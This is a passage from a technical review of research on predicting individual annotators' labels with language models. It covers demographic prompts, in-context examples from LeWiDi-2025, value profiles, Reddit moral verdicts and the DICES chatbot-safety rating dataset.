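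Fine-tuning did better than prompting on most tasks, even when the fine-tuned model saw only the text. When Llama 3 8B was prompted without fine-tuning, adding attributes raised macro-F1 by about 3 points on politeness but didn't change it or slightly lowered it on most other tasks. In a smaller experiment on known annotators, Mistral 7B showed the same pattern as the fine-tuned Llama model, improving slightly with attributes and more with IDs.

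### Attributes as a disguised ID

Demographic attributes helped predict the labels of annotators seen in training but not those of new annotators, possibly because a detailed profile can identify a person. In the intimacy dataset, 16 annotators are white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one is a Black man aged 35 to 39 with at most a high school education. His profile appears in training only with his own labels, so the model can learn his labeling habits without learning anything about other Black men.

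Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by comparing annotators whose profile was unique in the test set with annotators who had one of the most common profiles. If the model had learned about groups, attributes should have helped with common profiles, for which it had the most data. Instead, predictions improved most for annotators with unique profiles and did not improve consistently for those with common ones.

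The researchers mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their labels more strongly. The comparison doesn't rule this out. A stricter test would shuffle the profiles among annotators and keep each person's new profile the same throughout training and testing. If attributes worked only as an ID, the shuffled profiles would help as much as the real ones.

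Orlikowski and colleagues had already run a similar test with groups in their 2023 study of the ecological fallacy. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators and gave each annotator a separate model head, as Davani and colleagues had done. They then added a layer for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group. In a control version, they assigned annotators to these groups at random and kept the group sizes the same. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the larger groups.

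| Annotators | Separate heads only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

No difference between models was statistically significant for any group. For annotators aged 18 to 24, random groups gave the same one-point increase as real ones, so the increase probably came from the extra layer or from chance. But the model had already trained on other labels from the same people, so this experiment doesn't show whether demographics help when an annotator's labels aren't available.

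IDs also helped the model predict how ratings would be distributed on contested texts. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues measured how far the predicted ratings would have to move on average to match the real ones. If four people rate a text 1, 1, 5 and 5 and the model predicts 3 for all of them, each rating has to move two points, so the distance is 2. On the half of the texts with the most disagreement, models with IDs had the smallest distances. On every task except offensiveness, they did almost as well on these texts as on the others. These results are for annotators who were also in the training data.

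### Why one study found the opposite

Fleisig and colleagues found that, compared with using only the text, adding annotators' demographics improved predictions of toxicity ratings and adding annotator IDs made them worse.

The poor result for IDs may be due to the model, since Gordon and colleagues found with trained embeddings that knowing the individual does help on this toxicity dataset. Fleisig and colleagues used RoBERTa, which may have been unable to learn what each ID in the text meant from the few labels that person had given. Deng and colleagues found that writing IDs into the input didn't help BERT either. Llama 3 is much larger and may be better at linking an arbitrary number to a person's habits.

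The benefit from demographics may be partly real, since profiles explained more variance in this dataset than in any other that Hu and Collier studied. The scoring method may matter too. Fleisig and colleagues measured average error, which falls when a prediction moves from 2 to 3 and the true rating is 4. *Beyond Demographics* used macro-F1, which counts both predictions as wrong. Small corrections for group differences would therefore show up more clearly in Fleisig and colleagues' results.

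Some of the improvement may also come from the model using the descriptions to identify individual annotators, because most of the full descriptions fitted only one person. Testing the same model on new annotators would show how much of the improvement comes from differences between demographic groups.

### The cost of stereotyping

Demographic prompts can make predictions more accurate on average while making people in the same group look too similar. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions, with and without a profile that included age, education and occupation.

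Profiles improved the average correlation between predicted and real answers for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1 it rose from 0.584 to 0.613. The researchers then counted a person as "homogenised" if

distance(predicted answers, group's typical answers) < distance(person's real answers, group's typical answers)

When given profiles, GPT-5.1 homogenised 80.8% of people. Replacing the model's predictions with the answers of another person from the same group lowered the figure to about 50%.

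If a model has only a profile of someone, the prediction with the smallest expected error is usually close to the middle of the group, so even a perfect statistical model would homogenise most people. Homogenising therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model used the profile badly. Exaggerating the differences between groups is a clearer fault, and five of the seven models did this too.

Zhong and colleagues found that predictions moved away from the group's typical answers when they replaced the profile with a simulated conversation between the person and a chatbot. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate fell to 32.4%. But the correlation with the person's real answers also fell, to 0.539 with conversations about careers and 0.574 with conversations about investments, both lower than with no information at all. Another language model had written the conversations from the same profiles, so they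 added no facts about the real person.

Stereotyping harms dataset builders most when they simulate a panel with one member for each demographic group. Such a panel can't show disagreement within groups, and it may exaggerate differences between them. Users of the dataset might then mistake one model's guess for the shared opinion of, say, Hispanic women. But in Atil and colleagues' study, persona prompts made models less likely to predict the label that Hispanic women gave most often.

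A builder can check for these problems with a modest number of real labels. Hu and Collier recommend running their regression first, to see whether the available characteristics explain enough of the variance to be worth using. The builder can then compare the model's predictions from real and shuffled profiles. If the shuffled profiles do equally well, the demographic details are not helping the model predict individual annotators' labels.

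## Showing the model an annotator's earlier labels

Two annotators with the same demographic profile usually label some texts differently. A dataset builder who has some of an annotator's earlier labels can put those labelled items in the prompt as in-context examples, then add a new item and ask for its label. The same model can predict labels for many annotators if the builder changes the examples for each one.

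*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt. It contains ten replies to an imaginary friend called Steve, each with the same annotator's sarcasm rating from 1 to 6. For example, the annotator gave a 5 to "Did you go to a yard sale or something?", a reply to Steve turning up in a red tank top, green shorts and yellow sneakers. The prompt ends with a new exchange, in which Steve wears his shoes on his hands and the reply is "Are you 5 or 50?" The model has to predict the annotator's rating of this reply.

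### The LeWiDi-2025 shared task

LeWiDi-2025, the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised, compared this method with trained models on four datasets.

| Task | Labels | Items | Annotators | Training labels per annotator | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony of replies on social media, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 120 | 0.26 |
| Sarcasm of replies in imagined conversations | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 29 | 0.34 |
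| Paraphrase: whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 400 | 0.09 |
| Inference: whether a statement follows from a passage | Entailment, neutral or contradiction (one or more) | 500 | 4 | 361 | −0.06 |

The paraphrase and inference annotators also wrote a short explanation for each label. None of the tasks is about toxicity or safety, so the results may not carry over to safety labelling. Every annotator in the test sets also appears in the training data.

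Teams could predict soft labels, individual labels or both, and nine attempted individual labels. Leonardelli and colleagues report submissions from 15 teams, but their leaderboard lists only 13, plus two baselines. Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, who took part, also include the baselines in the total of 15 in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (2025).

The table shows the individual-prediction results of the three highest-ranked teams. Irony and inference use the error rate, and the other two use the normalised absolute distance. Lower is better for both measures.

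| Task | Most-frequent-label baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Sarcasm | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Paraphrase | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa use in-context examples, while twinhter uses a trained BERT model. Opt-ICL had the best average rank on both individual and soft labels. All three teams predicted individual labels first, then combined them into soft labels.

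Two of the participating teams describe the baseline as each annotator's own most frequent label, which makes it harder to beat than its name suggests. On irony, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than this baseline.

### Opt-ICL: training a model to use examples

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, start from Gemma 3 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters that has had no training in following instructions. Their method has three steps:

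1. **Post-training.** They fine-tune the model on more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary or the right answer is uncertain. Each training text contains a task description followed by a series of items and answers in random order.
2. **Fine-tuning on the target dataset.** They use the same format, but each training text now contains labels from only one annotator.
3. **Prediction.** The prompt gives the annotator's demographics, then as many randomly chosen past items as fit into 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then the new item. On average this leaves room for 16 examples for irony, 29 for sarcasm, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for inference.

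In the second step, let x_jt be the t-th item in annotator j's training text, y_jt the label, and d_j the task description with the annotator's demographics. Training minimises

L = −(the sum of log p(y_jt | d_j, x_j1, y_j1, …, x_j(t−1), y_j(t−1), x_jt) over all j and t)

The model predicts the first label in each text without any examples from that annotator, so it learns how annotators label in general. It predicts the twentieth after seeing 19 by the same person, so it also learns how far to adjust its prediction to that person. This is similar to partial pooling, except that the model learns from the data how much weight to give a person's own labels.

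For each new item, Sorensen and Choi calculate the model's probability for every possible label. They choose the most probable label for yes-or-no questions. For rating scales, they choose the median of the distribution, because it minimizes the expected absolute distance from the annotator's rating.

They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for individual labels:

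| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| With only one example | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Without fine-tuning on the target dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| Without post-training | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Without either kind of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
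| Gemma 3 27B without either kind of training | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Using one example instead of many made predictions significantly worse on all four tasks. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, and that difference was small. Earlier studies also found that demographic prompts had weak effects.

Whether to fine-tune first depends on the amount of data. Fine-tuning on the target dataset helped on irony and sarcasm, which have about 60,000 and 26,000 training labels, but made no significant difference on the other two tasks, which have about 1,600 or fewer. A 27-billion-parameter model without the extra training still did worse on irony and sarcasm than the full 12-billion-parameter system. Post-training on 40 other datasets helped significantly only on irony, though none of them included irony detection, and Sorensen and Choi don't know why.

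The paraphrase result suggests that examples are more useful in the prompt than in the training data alone. The model had trained on the labels of all four annotators, and the paraphrase prompts included their IDs, so it could have learned to link each ID to that person's habits. Even so, the distance rose from 0.119 to 0.216 when the prompt contained only one example. (The researchers left the IDs out of the other three tasks' prompts by mistake.)

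These experiments don't include the control that He and colleagues recommend, replacing the annotator's examples with another person's. Some of the benefit could therefore come from information about the task rather than the annotator. That is less likely for the versions fine-tuned on irony and sarcasm, which had already learned the task from thousands of labels.

### How many examples, and which ones

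Sorensen and Choi compared one example with 16 to 35, but didn't test intermediate or larger numbers. Lo and colleagues found that five examples often helped, and DeMeVa did well with ten. No one in the shared task established how many examples it takes for the benefit to level off.

Longer prompts also take longer to process. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one GPU to predict the 18,693 irony test labels, or about 4.5 seconds per label. Using the same examples in every prompt for a given annotator could reduce this time, because the computer could process them once and reuse the result for each new text.

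Choosing examples separately for each new text rules out most of that saving, so it needs to improve accuracy to be worthwhile. Ignatev and colleagues compared two ways of choosing ten examples. The first looks for texts similar to the new one. It converts every text into a list of numbers, measures the similarity between lists, and adds examples one at a time. Each time, it picks the text x with the highest value of

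0.7 × (similarity of x to the new text) − 0.3 × (highest similarity of x to an example already chosen)

The second term keeps the ten examples from being near-copies of the same text. The other method, stratified sampling, draws examples at random, regardless of content, so that each label appears about as often as the annotator uses it. If a person rates 40% of replies as 1, about four of the ten examples will have that rating.

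Ignatev and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, without fine-tuning. The choice of method never changed an individual-label score by more than 0.02. With GPT-4o, similar examples were slightly better on irony (0.294 against 0.300, where lower is better) and stratified ones on sarcasm (0.172 against 0.175). Stratified examples had a clearer advantage on sarcasm when the researchers combined the predictions into soft labels. They didn't test purely random examples, but Opt-ICL's results show that these can work well.

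The choice of model mattered much more. On irony, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had error rates between 0.375 and 0.399, well above the baseline's 0.316. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to the two models' weaker support for some of the nine languages.

The examples helped the models pick up annotators' habits. One paraphrase annotator often rated unrelated questions 0, where the others gave negative ratings. The models also tended to predict 0 for this annotator's unrelated questions, and they never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. These annotators may differ only in how they use the scale.

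### What the explanations gave away

The team twinhter had the lowest errors on paraphrase and inference. *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) describes their fairly simple model. They turn each text into several training examples, one for each annotator who labelled it. A small version of BERT converts the text into a list of numbers, and the model joins this to a second list that represents the annotator's details, such as age, gender and education. A final layer predicts the label from the combined list.

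For paraphrase and inference, they also attach the annotator's own explanation to the text. They describe this step for the datasets as a whole and mention no exception for test items, so the model very probably saw test explanations too, though they don't explicitly say so.

Showing the model the annotator's explanation for the label it has to predict would make the task much easier. For example, one annotator rated two questions about starting work at different companies as −1 and explained, "The companies are different." This explanation gives the annotator's reason for thinking the questions differed, so the model mainly has to convert that reason into a number. A builder who wants to predict a missing label won't have its explanation, because annotators write explanations when they label.

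Opt-ICL's prompts include explanations for past items but end before the new item's rating and explanation. DeMeVa also appears to have used explanations only with its examples. They had a small effect in DeMeVa's tests. With stratified examples, explanations reduced GPT-4o's distance on paraphrase from 0.14 to 0.13 and its error on inference from 0.25 to 0.23. For Llama, they raised the inference error from 0.22 to 0.25.

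Twinhter's inference error, by contrast, was less than half of Opt-ICL's. Its scores of 0.080 and 0.124 are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can predict labels that annotators haven't given yet. DeMeVa's 0.228 on inference and Opt-ICL's 0.119 on paraphrase are better guides.

### Why irony improved so little

Individual prediction appears at first to work with four annotators and fail with hundreds. Nguyen and Dang suggest that their own model shows this pattern because a small, fixed group gives it many labels from each person, while the larger datasets contain only basic personal details, some of them missing.

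The pattern is weaker without twinhter's scores. The better of the other two systems reduces the baseline's error by 9% on irony, 35% on sarcasm, 67% on paraphrase and 34% on inference. Sarcasm has the most annotators and the fewest labels per person, yet its error falls about as much as it does for inference, which has four annotators.

Having many labels from each person isn't enough either. The five models that Sarumi and colleagues compared all had an error of 0.350 on inference, slightly worse than the baseline. These models used fixed numerical summaries of the texts, which may have lost the details this task depends on.

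Differences between the baselines explain some of the pattern. Always predicting a person's most frequent label works poorly on an 11-point scale. On paraphrase, its distance was 0.362, barely better than the 0.367 from random guessing. When the score is a distance, the person's median label is a better constant prediction. If someone rates ten replies 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, always predicting 1 misses by 1.8 points on average, while always predicting the median, 3, misses by 1.4. Part of the improvement on sarcasm and paraphrase may therefore come from choosing a better number for each person, without understanding the text any better.

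Irony is a yes-or-no task, so the best constant prediction is the most frequent label, which was right 68.4% of the time. Opt-ICL was right 71.1% of the time. If the irony annotators were as inconsistent as the people in Abercrombie and colleagues' studies, the highest achievable accuracy would be between 75% and 85%, and Opt-ICL would have made between about a sixth and two fifths of the possible improvement over the constant prediction. Nobody has measured these annotators' consistency, so the true share is unknown.

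Language models also tend to miss irony that isn't obvious from the words. Ignatev and colleagues describe a post about the old days, when a few small coins could last a day, and the reply "How old are you?" More than half the annotators called the reply ironic, though it looks like a plain question. The researchers found that models often predict unanimous agreement on such texts.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Without being trained on the data, the model predicted every annotator's label for a text at once, and ten attempts were combined by majority vote. Its error on irony was 0.414, far worse than the baseline.

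### Value profiles

Opt-ICL can't use past labels that don't fit in the prompt, and a builder can't tell from a list of examples what the model has learned about a person. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a value profile, a short written description of the values that seem to explain someone's labels. A profile might include "High tolerance for offensive language".

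One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's labelled items and writes a profile of that person. A second model, the decoder, uses the profile to predict the person's label for a new item. The researchers prompt the encoder without fine-tuning it, and the best version used Gemini 1.5 Pro. They fine-tune the decoder, Gemma 2 9B, on real labels.

Unlike LeWiDi-2025, this study tested annotators who were absent from training. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the annotators and tested it on the other half. For each test annotator, they wrote the profile from some of the labels and tried to predict the rest. They also trained decoders that, instead of the profile, received the annotator's demographics, the labelled items themselves, or no information about the annotator.

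They measure how much each kind of information helps by how much it reduces the decoder's loss. Let H be the average of −log p(y_ij) over the test labels, where p(y_ij) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct label. Then

information = H(without information about the person) − H(with it)

share preserved by profiles = information from profiles / information from examples

If the loss is 1.00 with neither examples nor a profile, 0.90 with examples and 0.93 with a profile, the profile preserves 70% of the reduction that the examples give (0.07 / 0.10). This share can be high even when the examples reduce the loss very little.

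The study used six datasets. Two of them, with fewer than 10,000 labels each, gave noisy results. The other four were:

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions put to Americans | about 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hate speech | Judging online comments | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | about 4,500 | 199,000 |

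The researchers treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a separate annotator, so this result shows that a model can apply a stated principle, not that it can predict a person's moral views.

On all four datasets, examples significantly improved predictions for new annotators, and Gemini's profiles preserved more than 70% of the information in the examples. Profiles written by two smaller models helped on three of the datasets but not on DICES. Demographics added little except on OpinionQA, where knowing someone's politics helps predict their political opinions. OpinionQA was also the only dataset on which demographics were more informative than profiles.

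The researchers also tested how many different profiles they needed. They started with 100 profiles and searched for a small set V that minimises

the sum, over all annotators j, of the lowest loss that any profile in V gives on j's labels

Each annotator then receives the profile that best predicts their known labels. This works even if no two annotators have labelled the same item. On DICES, two profiles preserved 60% of the information from examples, and eight did about as well as an individual profile for each annotator. On hate speech, a few shared profiles captured much less.

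The two DICES profiles mainly separate people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people who react strongly to negativity. Much of what they capture may therefore be strictness, which a builder could estimate more easily by counting each person's labels. Using four profiles adds finer distinctions, such as whether context and intent matter.

A profile's main advantage is that people can read it. To test whether predictions follow from a profile's wording, the researchers gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities and asked it to match them. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked pairs of profiles with very different predictions, so pairs with more similar predictions would probably be harder to match.

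A readable profile can still be wrong about the person, because several sets of values could explain the same few labels and the encoder may describe only one. For example, someone who rarely marks comments as toxic might value free speech, or might read the guidelines narrowly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own, which would also address the concern that annotators may not want a model to infer their values.

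## Predicting a person's moral verdicts

To give a moral verdict, an annotator has to judge what somebody did, not just react to the words of a text. In one story from Reddit, a salesperson knocks, and the writer says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before the visitor can speak. A friend calls this rude, while the writer thinks it saved them both time. Readers who agree on the facts can reach different verdicts if one cares more about courtesy and another about being left alone at home. To predict a person's verdict, a model has to identify which considerations conflict in the story and how that person usually weighs them.

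Readers hear only the writer's side of the conflict. Two people with the same values may disagree because one trusts the account and the other suspects it leaves something out.

People tend to agree more about what a text is doing than about whether it is acceptable. In *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), 57 students, activists and researchers labeled YouTube comments about celebrities in public controversies. Their agreement was 0.50 on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity and 0.22 on how unacceptable the comment was.

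### Verdicts from Reddit

Most of the data come from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with a short code, such as NTA for "not the asshole", and usually explain their verdict. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 verdicts. Half the stories have eight verdicts or fewer.

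| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| The other person is in the wrong | 54.4% |
| The writer is in the wrong | 29.8% |
| Nobody is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| Everybody is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

Writers sometimes edit their stories after reading the comments, and these edits could reveal the verdicts to a model. The researchers therefore recovered each story's original text from a copy that an automated account had posted.

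Scruples records how many people gave each verdict but not who gave it, so it can test predictions of the soft label or the majority label, but not of individual labels. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that knew the true share of each verdict would reach a macro-F1 of only 0.71, because the most common verdict among a few commenters may not be the most common in the whole community. Their best RoBERTa model reached 0.31. On the simpler task of choosing the less ethical of two briefly described actions, it reached 0.78, and the estimated maximum was 0.85. They concluded that the models had more trouble with complicated stories than with basic moral judgments. Current models are much better at following such stories.

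*Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) predicted individual verdicts from the same forum, using data that kept the commenters' identities. It simplified the verdicts to "at fault" and "not at fault" and included only people with more than five verdicts, which left about 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 people.

Unlike paid annotators, these commenters choose which stories to judge, so someone who comments mainly when angry may look stricter than they are. They may also know the popular view before they write, because readers can upvote verdicts they agree with, as *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes. A model trained on these verdicts may not predict what the same people would say if they were assigned a story and judged it alone.

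### Verdicts on new stories

Plepi and colleagues gave a small language model a story's title and some information about the commenter, drawn mostly from that person's comments on other stories. They compared five ways of representing a commenter:

- the average of the numerical summaries of the person's comments
- a random sample of the comments, placed before the title
- the output of a network trained to recognise who wrote a comment
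- a network that links people who commented on the same stories
- an ID

The table shows accuracy followed by macro-F1. In the random split, both the story and the commenter may also appear in the training data.

| Information about the commenter | Random split | New stories | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of comments | 86.1 / 83.3 | 66.5 / 56.2 | 86.0 / 83.2 |
| Sample of comments | 83.9 / 80.6 | 69.6 / 52.9 | 70.2 / 41.2 |
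| Authorship network | 85.5 / 82.4 | 68.4 / 56.1 | 85.2 / 82.3 |
| Network of commenters | 86.0 / 83.0 | 67.8 / 54.4 | 85.6 / 82.7 |
| ID | 85.1 / 82.1 | 66.7 / 55.0 | 84.3 / 81.1 |

The models scored high on new people almost entirely because they had seen other people's verdicts on the same stories. Even the model given only IDs was right 84.3% of the time, and averaging the person's comments added less than two points.

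On new stories, every version was less accurate than always predicting "not at fault", which was right 71% of the time. The models did better on macro-F1. The 50% baseline that Plepi and colleagues give is roughly the score for guessing each verdict as often as it occurs. Always predicting "not at fault" gives about 41%, which is also what the model with sampled comments scored for new people. That model had probably learned to give everyone the same answer.

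Plepi and colleagues found higher scores for conflicts within families than for conflicts between strangers or colleagues, and concluded that personal information helps more when the people in the story are close. They didn't report a text-only model for each type of conflict, so family conflicts may simply be easier to judge. They also gave models the commenter's explanation with the verdict removed. Accuracy on new stories then reached at most 84.2%, compared with 83.0% for a text-only model given the explanation.

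Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) reported the missing baseline in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, using a closely related version of the data, again with new stories. They varied which of a person's other forum comments the model received.

| Comments by the person | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| All | 65.9 | 55.9 |
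| Five at random | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Five most similar to the new story | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Thirty most similar | 68.8 | 59.2 |

Using all of a person's comments was no better than using none, probably because averaging diluted the few relevant ones. Choosing the five most similar comments raised macro-F1 by 6.6 points. However, about 70% of the verdicts were "not at fault", so even the best version was only slightly more accurate than always giving that answer. The study didn't test similar comments by other people as a control.

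The researchers expected statements about the commenters, such as their age, job, opinions or family, to be especially useful. Restricting the model to comments with such statements gave a macro-F1 of 56.0 to 58.6, depending on the type of statement. About three quarters of the most similar comments contained no such statements, so the restriction removed most of the useful comments. A person's reaction to a similar conflict was apparently more informative than facts about their life.

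Trained models have gained more from annotator information on a related but different task, deciding which moral values a tweet expresses rather than whether someone behaved badly. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), adding a component for each annotator raised macro-F1 for labels about authority from 57.3 to 71.3.

### Language models and individual verdicts

Few studies test whether large language models can predict a particular person's moral verdicts. More often, researchers study the models' own verdicts. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that most of the models it tested blamed the writer more than people did, and that giving the models invented personas changed their verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a story from a different perspective reversed more than a fifth of the models' verdicts. Neither result shows how well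 a model can predict an individual's verdict, but a model this sensitive to how a story is told may also make unstable predictions about people.

Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *SOLAR*, tested individual prediction with GPT-4o on the forum's eight most active commenters, who had each given between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts. GPT-4o predicted whether the person would find the writer's behaviour acceptable. Their method, SOLAR, chooses which of the person's past comments to show it:

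1. A language model reads each past story and comment, identifies the values in conflict and records which one the commenter favoured.
2. The researchers group similar values, which gives 111 general ones, such as "Personal Autonomy and Freedom".
3. For a new story, the system finds five past comments that involved similar value conflicts and adds them to the prompt.

The recorded choices suggest that people weigh values differently. When respect for boundaries conflicted with social expectations, one commenter favoured boundaries 90% of the time and another 45%. But a language model inferred these values, and nobody checked them with the commenters.

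The table shows macro-F1. Two of the eight people were very lenient, calling less than 8% of behaviour unacceptable. Contested stories are those where fewer than 70% of commenters agreed on a verdict.

| Method | All eight people | Two lenient people | All eight, contested stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned for each person | 70.5 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o with random comments by other people | 72.2 | 64.5 | 52.7 |
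| GPT-4o with random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 73.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o with titles and verdicts from five similar stories | 72.9 | 67.0 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o with comments on five similar stories | 76.8 | 72.9 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o with SOLAR | 78.1 | 73.1 | 60.6 |

GPT-4o scored 72.2 when given other people's comments, so most of its success came from judging the story as a typical reader would. Replacing these with randomly chosen comments by the person being predicted added only 2.8 points. If the overall score is a plain average over the eight people, the two lenient ones account for about three quarters of that improvement, and scores for the other six rose by less than a point on average. The comments probably helped mainly by showing GPT-4o that two of the people were lenient.

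For the other six people, comments on similar stories improved predictions by about 2.5 points over random comments by the same person. The explanations in these comments also helped, since titles and verdicts alone did little better than other people's comments. A dataset builder who wants to predict moral verdicts should therefore consider asking annotators to explain some of their labels in a sentence.

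SOLAR's score fell to 60.6 on contested stories, where individual prediction would be most useful. The much smaller RoBERTa scored about the same. It isn't clear how much of the remaining error is noise, because the study didn't measure how often the eight people would contradict themselves. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of these public discussions. The results are weak evidence about ordinary annotators, who rarely provide more than a thousand past verdicts to choose from.

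*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test that avoids one-sided stories. Each of 132 people made 40 decisions about who should receive a kidney, based on randomly generated facts about the patients. A language model is given 20 of a person's decisions and predicts the other 20. The researchers compare its predictions with those of simple models trained on the 20 decisions it was given. This makes it easier to separate how a person weighs considerations from how they interpret a story.

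### Moral values and offensiveness ratings

If a person's moral verdicts depend on their values, asking about those values directly might help to predict the verdicts. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest dataset with the information to test this, although it contains offensiveness ratings, not verdicts on conduct. Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries in eight regions. Each rated about 40 English comments on a five-point scale, and every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region.

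The participants also completed a questionnaire with 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." It scores people from 1 to 5 on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

Xu and Jurgens cite work by Davani and colleagues for the claim that moral values influence offensiveness judgments more than geographic or cultural background does. The published figures support the narrower claim that ratings vary more between individuals than between countries or regions. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. But the 39.5% includes every stable difference in how strictly people rate, whatever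 its cause, and the moral values questionnaire explains little of it.

A person who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced countries of Asia to 1.19 in Arab countries. That gap of 0.39 is nearly three times the effect of one point on care.

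The share of variance that care explains can be estimated from these figures. The ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 1.35, and so a variance of about 1.8. Even if people's care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, which is large for a scale from 1 to 5, they would contribute

0.14² × 1² ≈ 0.02

This is about 1% of the total variance, less than the 3.6% for country and region together.

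The 2024 paper also grouped participants by their questionnaire answers and compared agreement within each group to agreement with everyone else. Six of the eight regions were significantly more cohesive than expected by chance, but only one of the six moral groups was. That group was the most cohesive of all, yet agreement within it was only 0.18.

Neither paper tests whether the questionnaire improves predictions for individuals, and such a test seems to be missing from the literature. For someone who has already labelled a few comments, the improvement would probably be small. If strictness accounts for 39.5% of the variance, the average of ten ratings of randomly chosen comments captures

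0.395 / (0.395 + 0.605/10) ≈ 87%

of the differences in strictness between people. Care scores would capture about 3% at most. Ten labels also take less time to collect than answers to 36 statements. A questionnaire's main advantage is that it is available for someone who has labelled nothing, unlike the value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues infer from a person's labels.

Values might still help to predict which texts a person objects to, even if they are little help in predicting how strict that person is overall. Lo, Araque and colleagues divided their 57 annotators into two groups by their answers to an earlier version of the questionnaire. Both groups' unacceptability ratings averaged 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the group that cared more about loyalty, authority and purity was stricter about comments on Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient about comments on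 the singer Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72). These differences are small, and one group had only 16 people. A proper test would train a model on the same labels with and without questionnaire answers, then try it on new people and new texts, with shuffled answers as a control.

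## Predicting individual raters' safety judgments in DICES

Properly testing predictions of one person's labels requires many labels from that person and many from other people for the same texts. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, has both. It has two parts, DICES-350 and DICES-990, each named after the number of conversations it contains (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*).

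### Conversations and questions

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Each has at most five turns. For DICES-350, the researchers chose equal numbers of conversations previously labelled "safe" and "unsafe". Experts judged more than 40% of the 350 to be benign, mostly banter, and rated the rest debatable, moderate or extreme in roughly equal numbers. About 22% concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender.

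| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before quality filtering | 123 | 173 |
| Raters after quality filtering | 104 | 160 |
| Where the raters live | United States | United States and India |
| Conversations per rater | All 350 | Only some |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Safety label from an expert | Every conversation | None |

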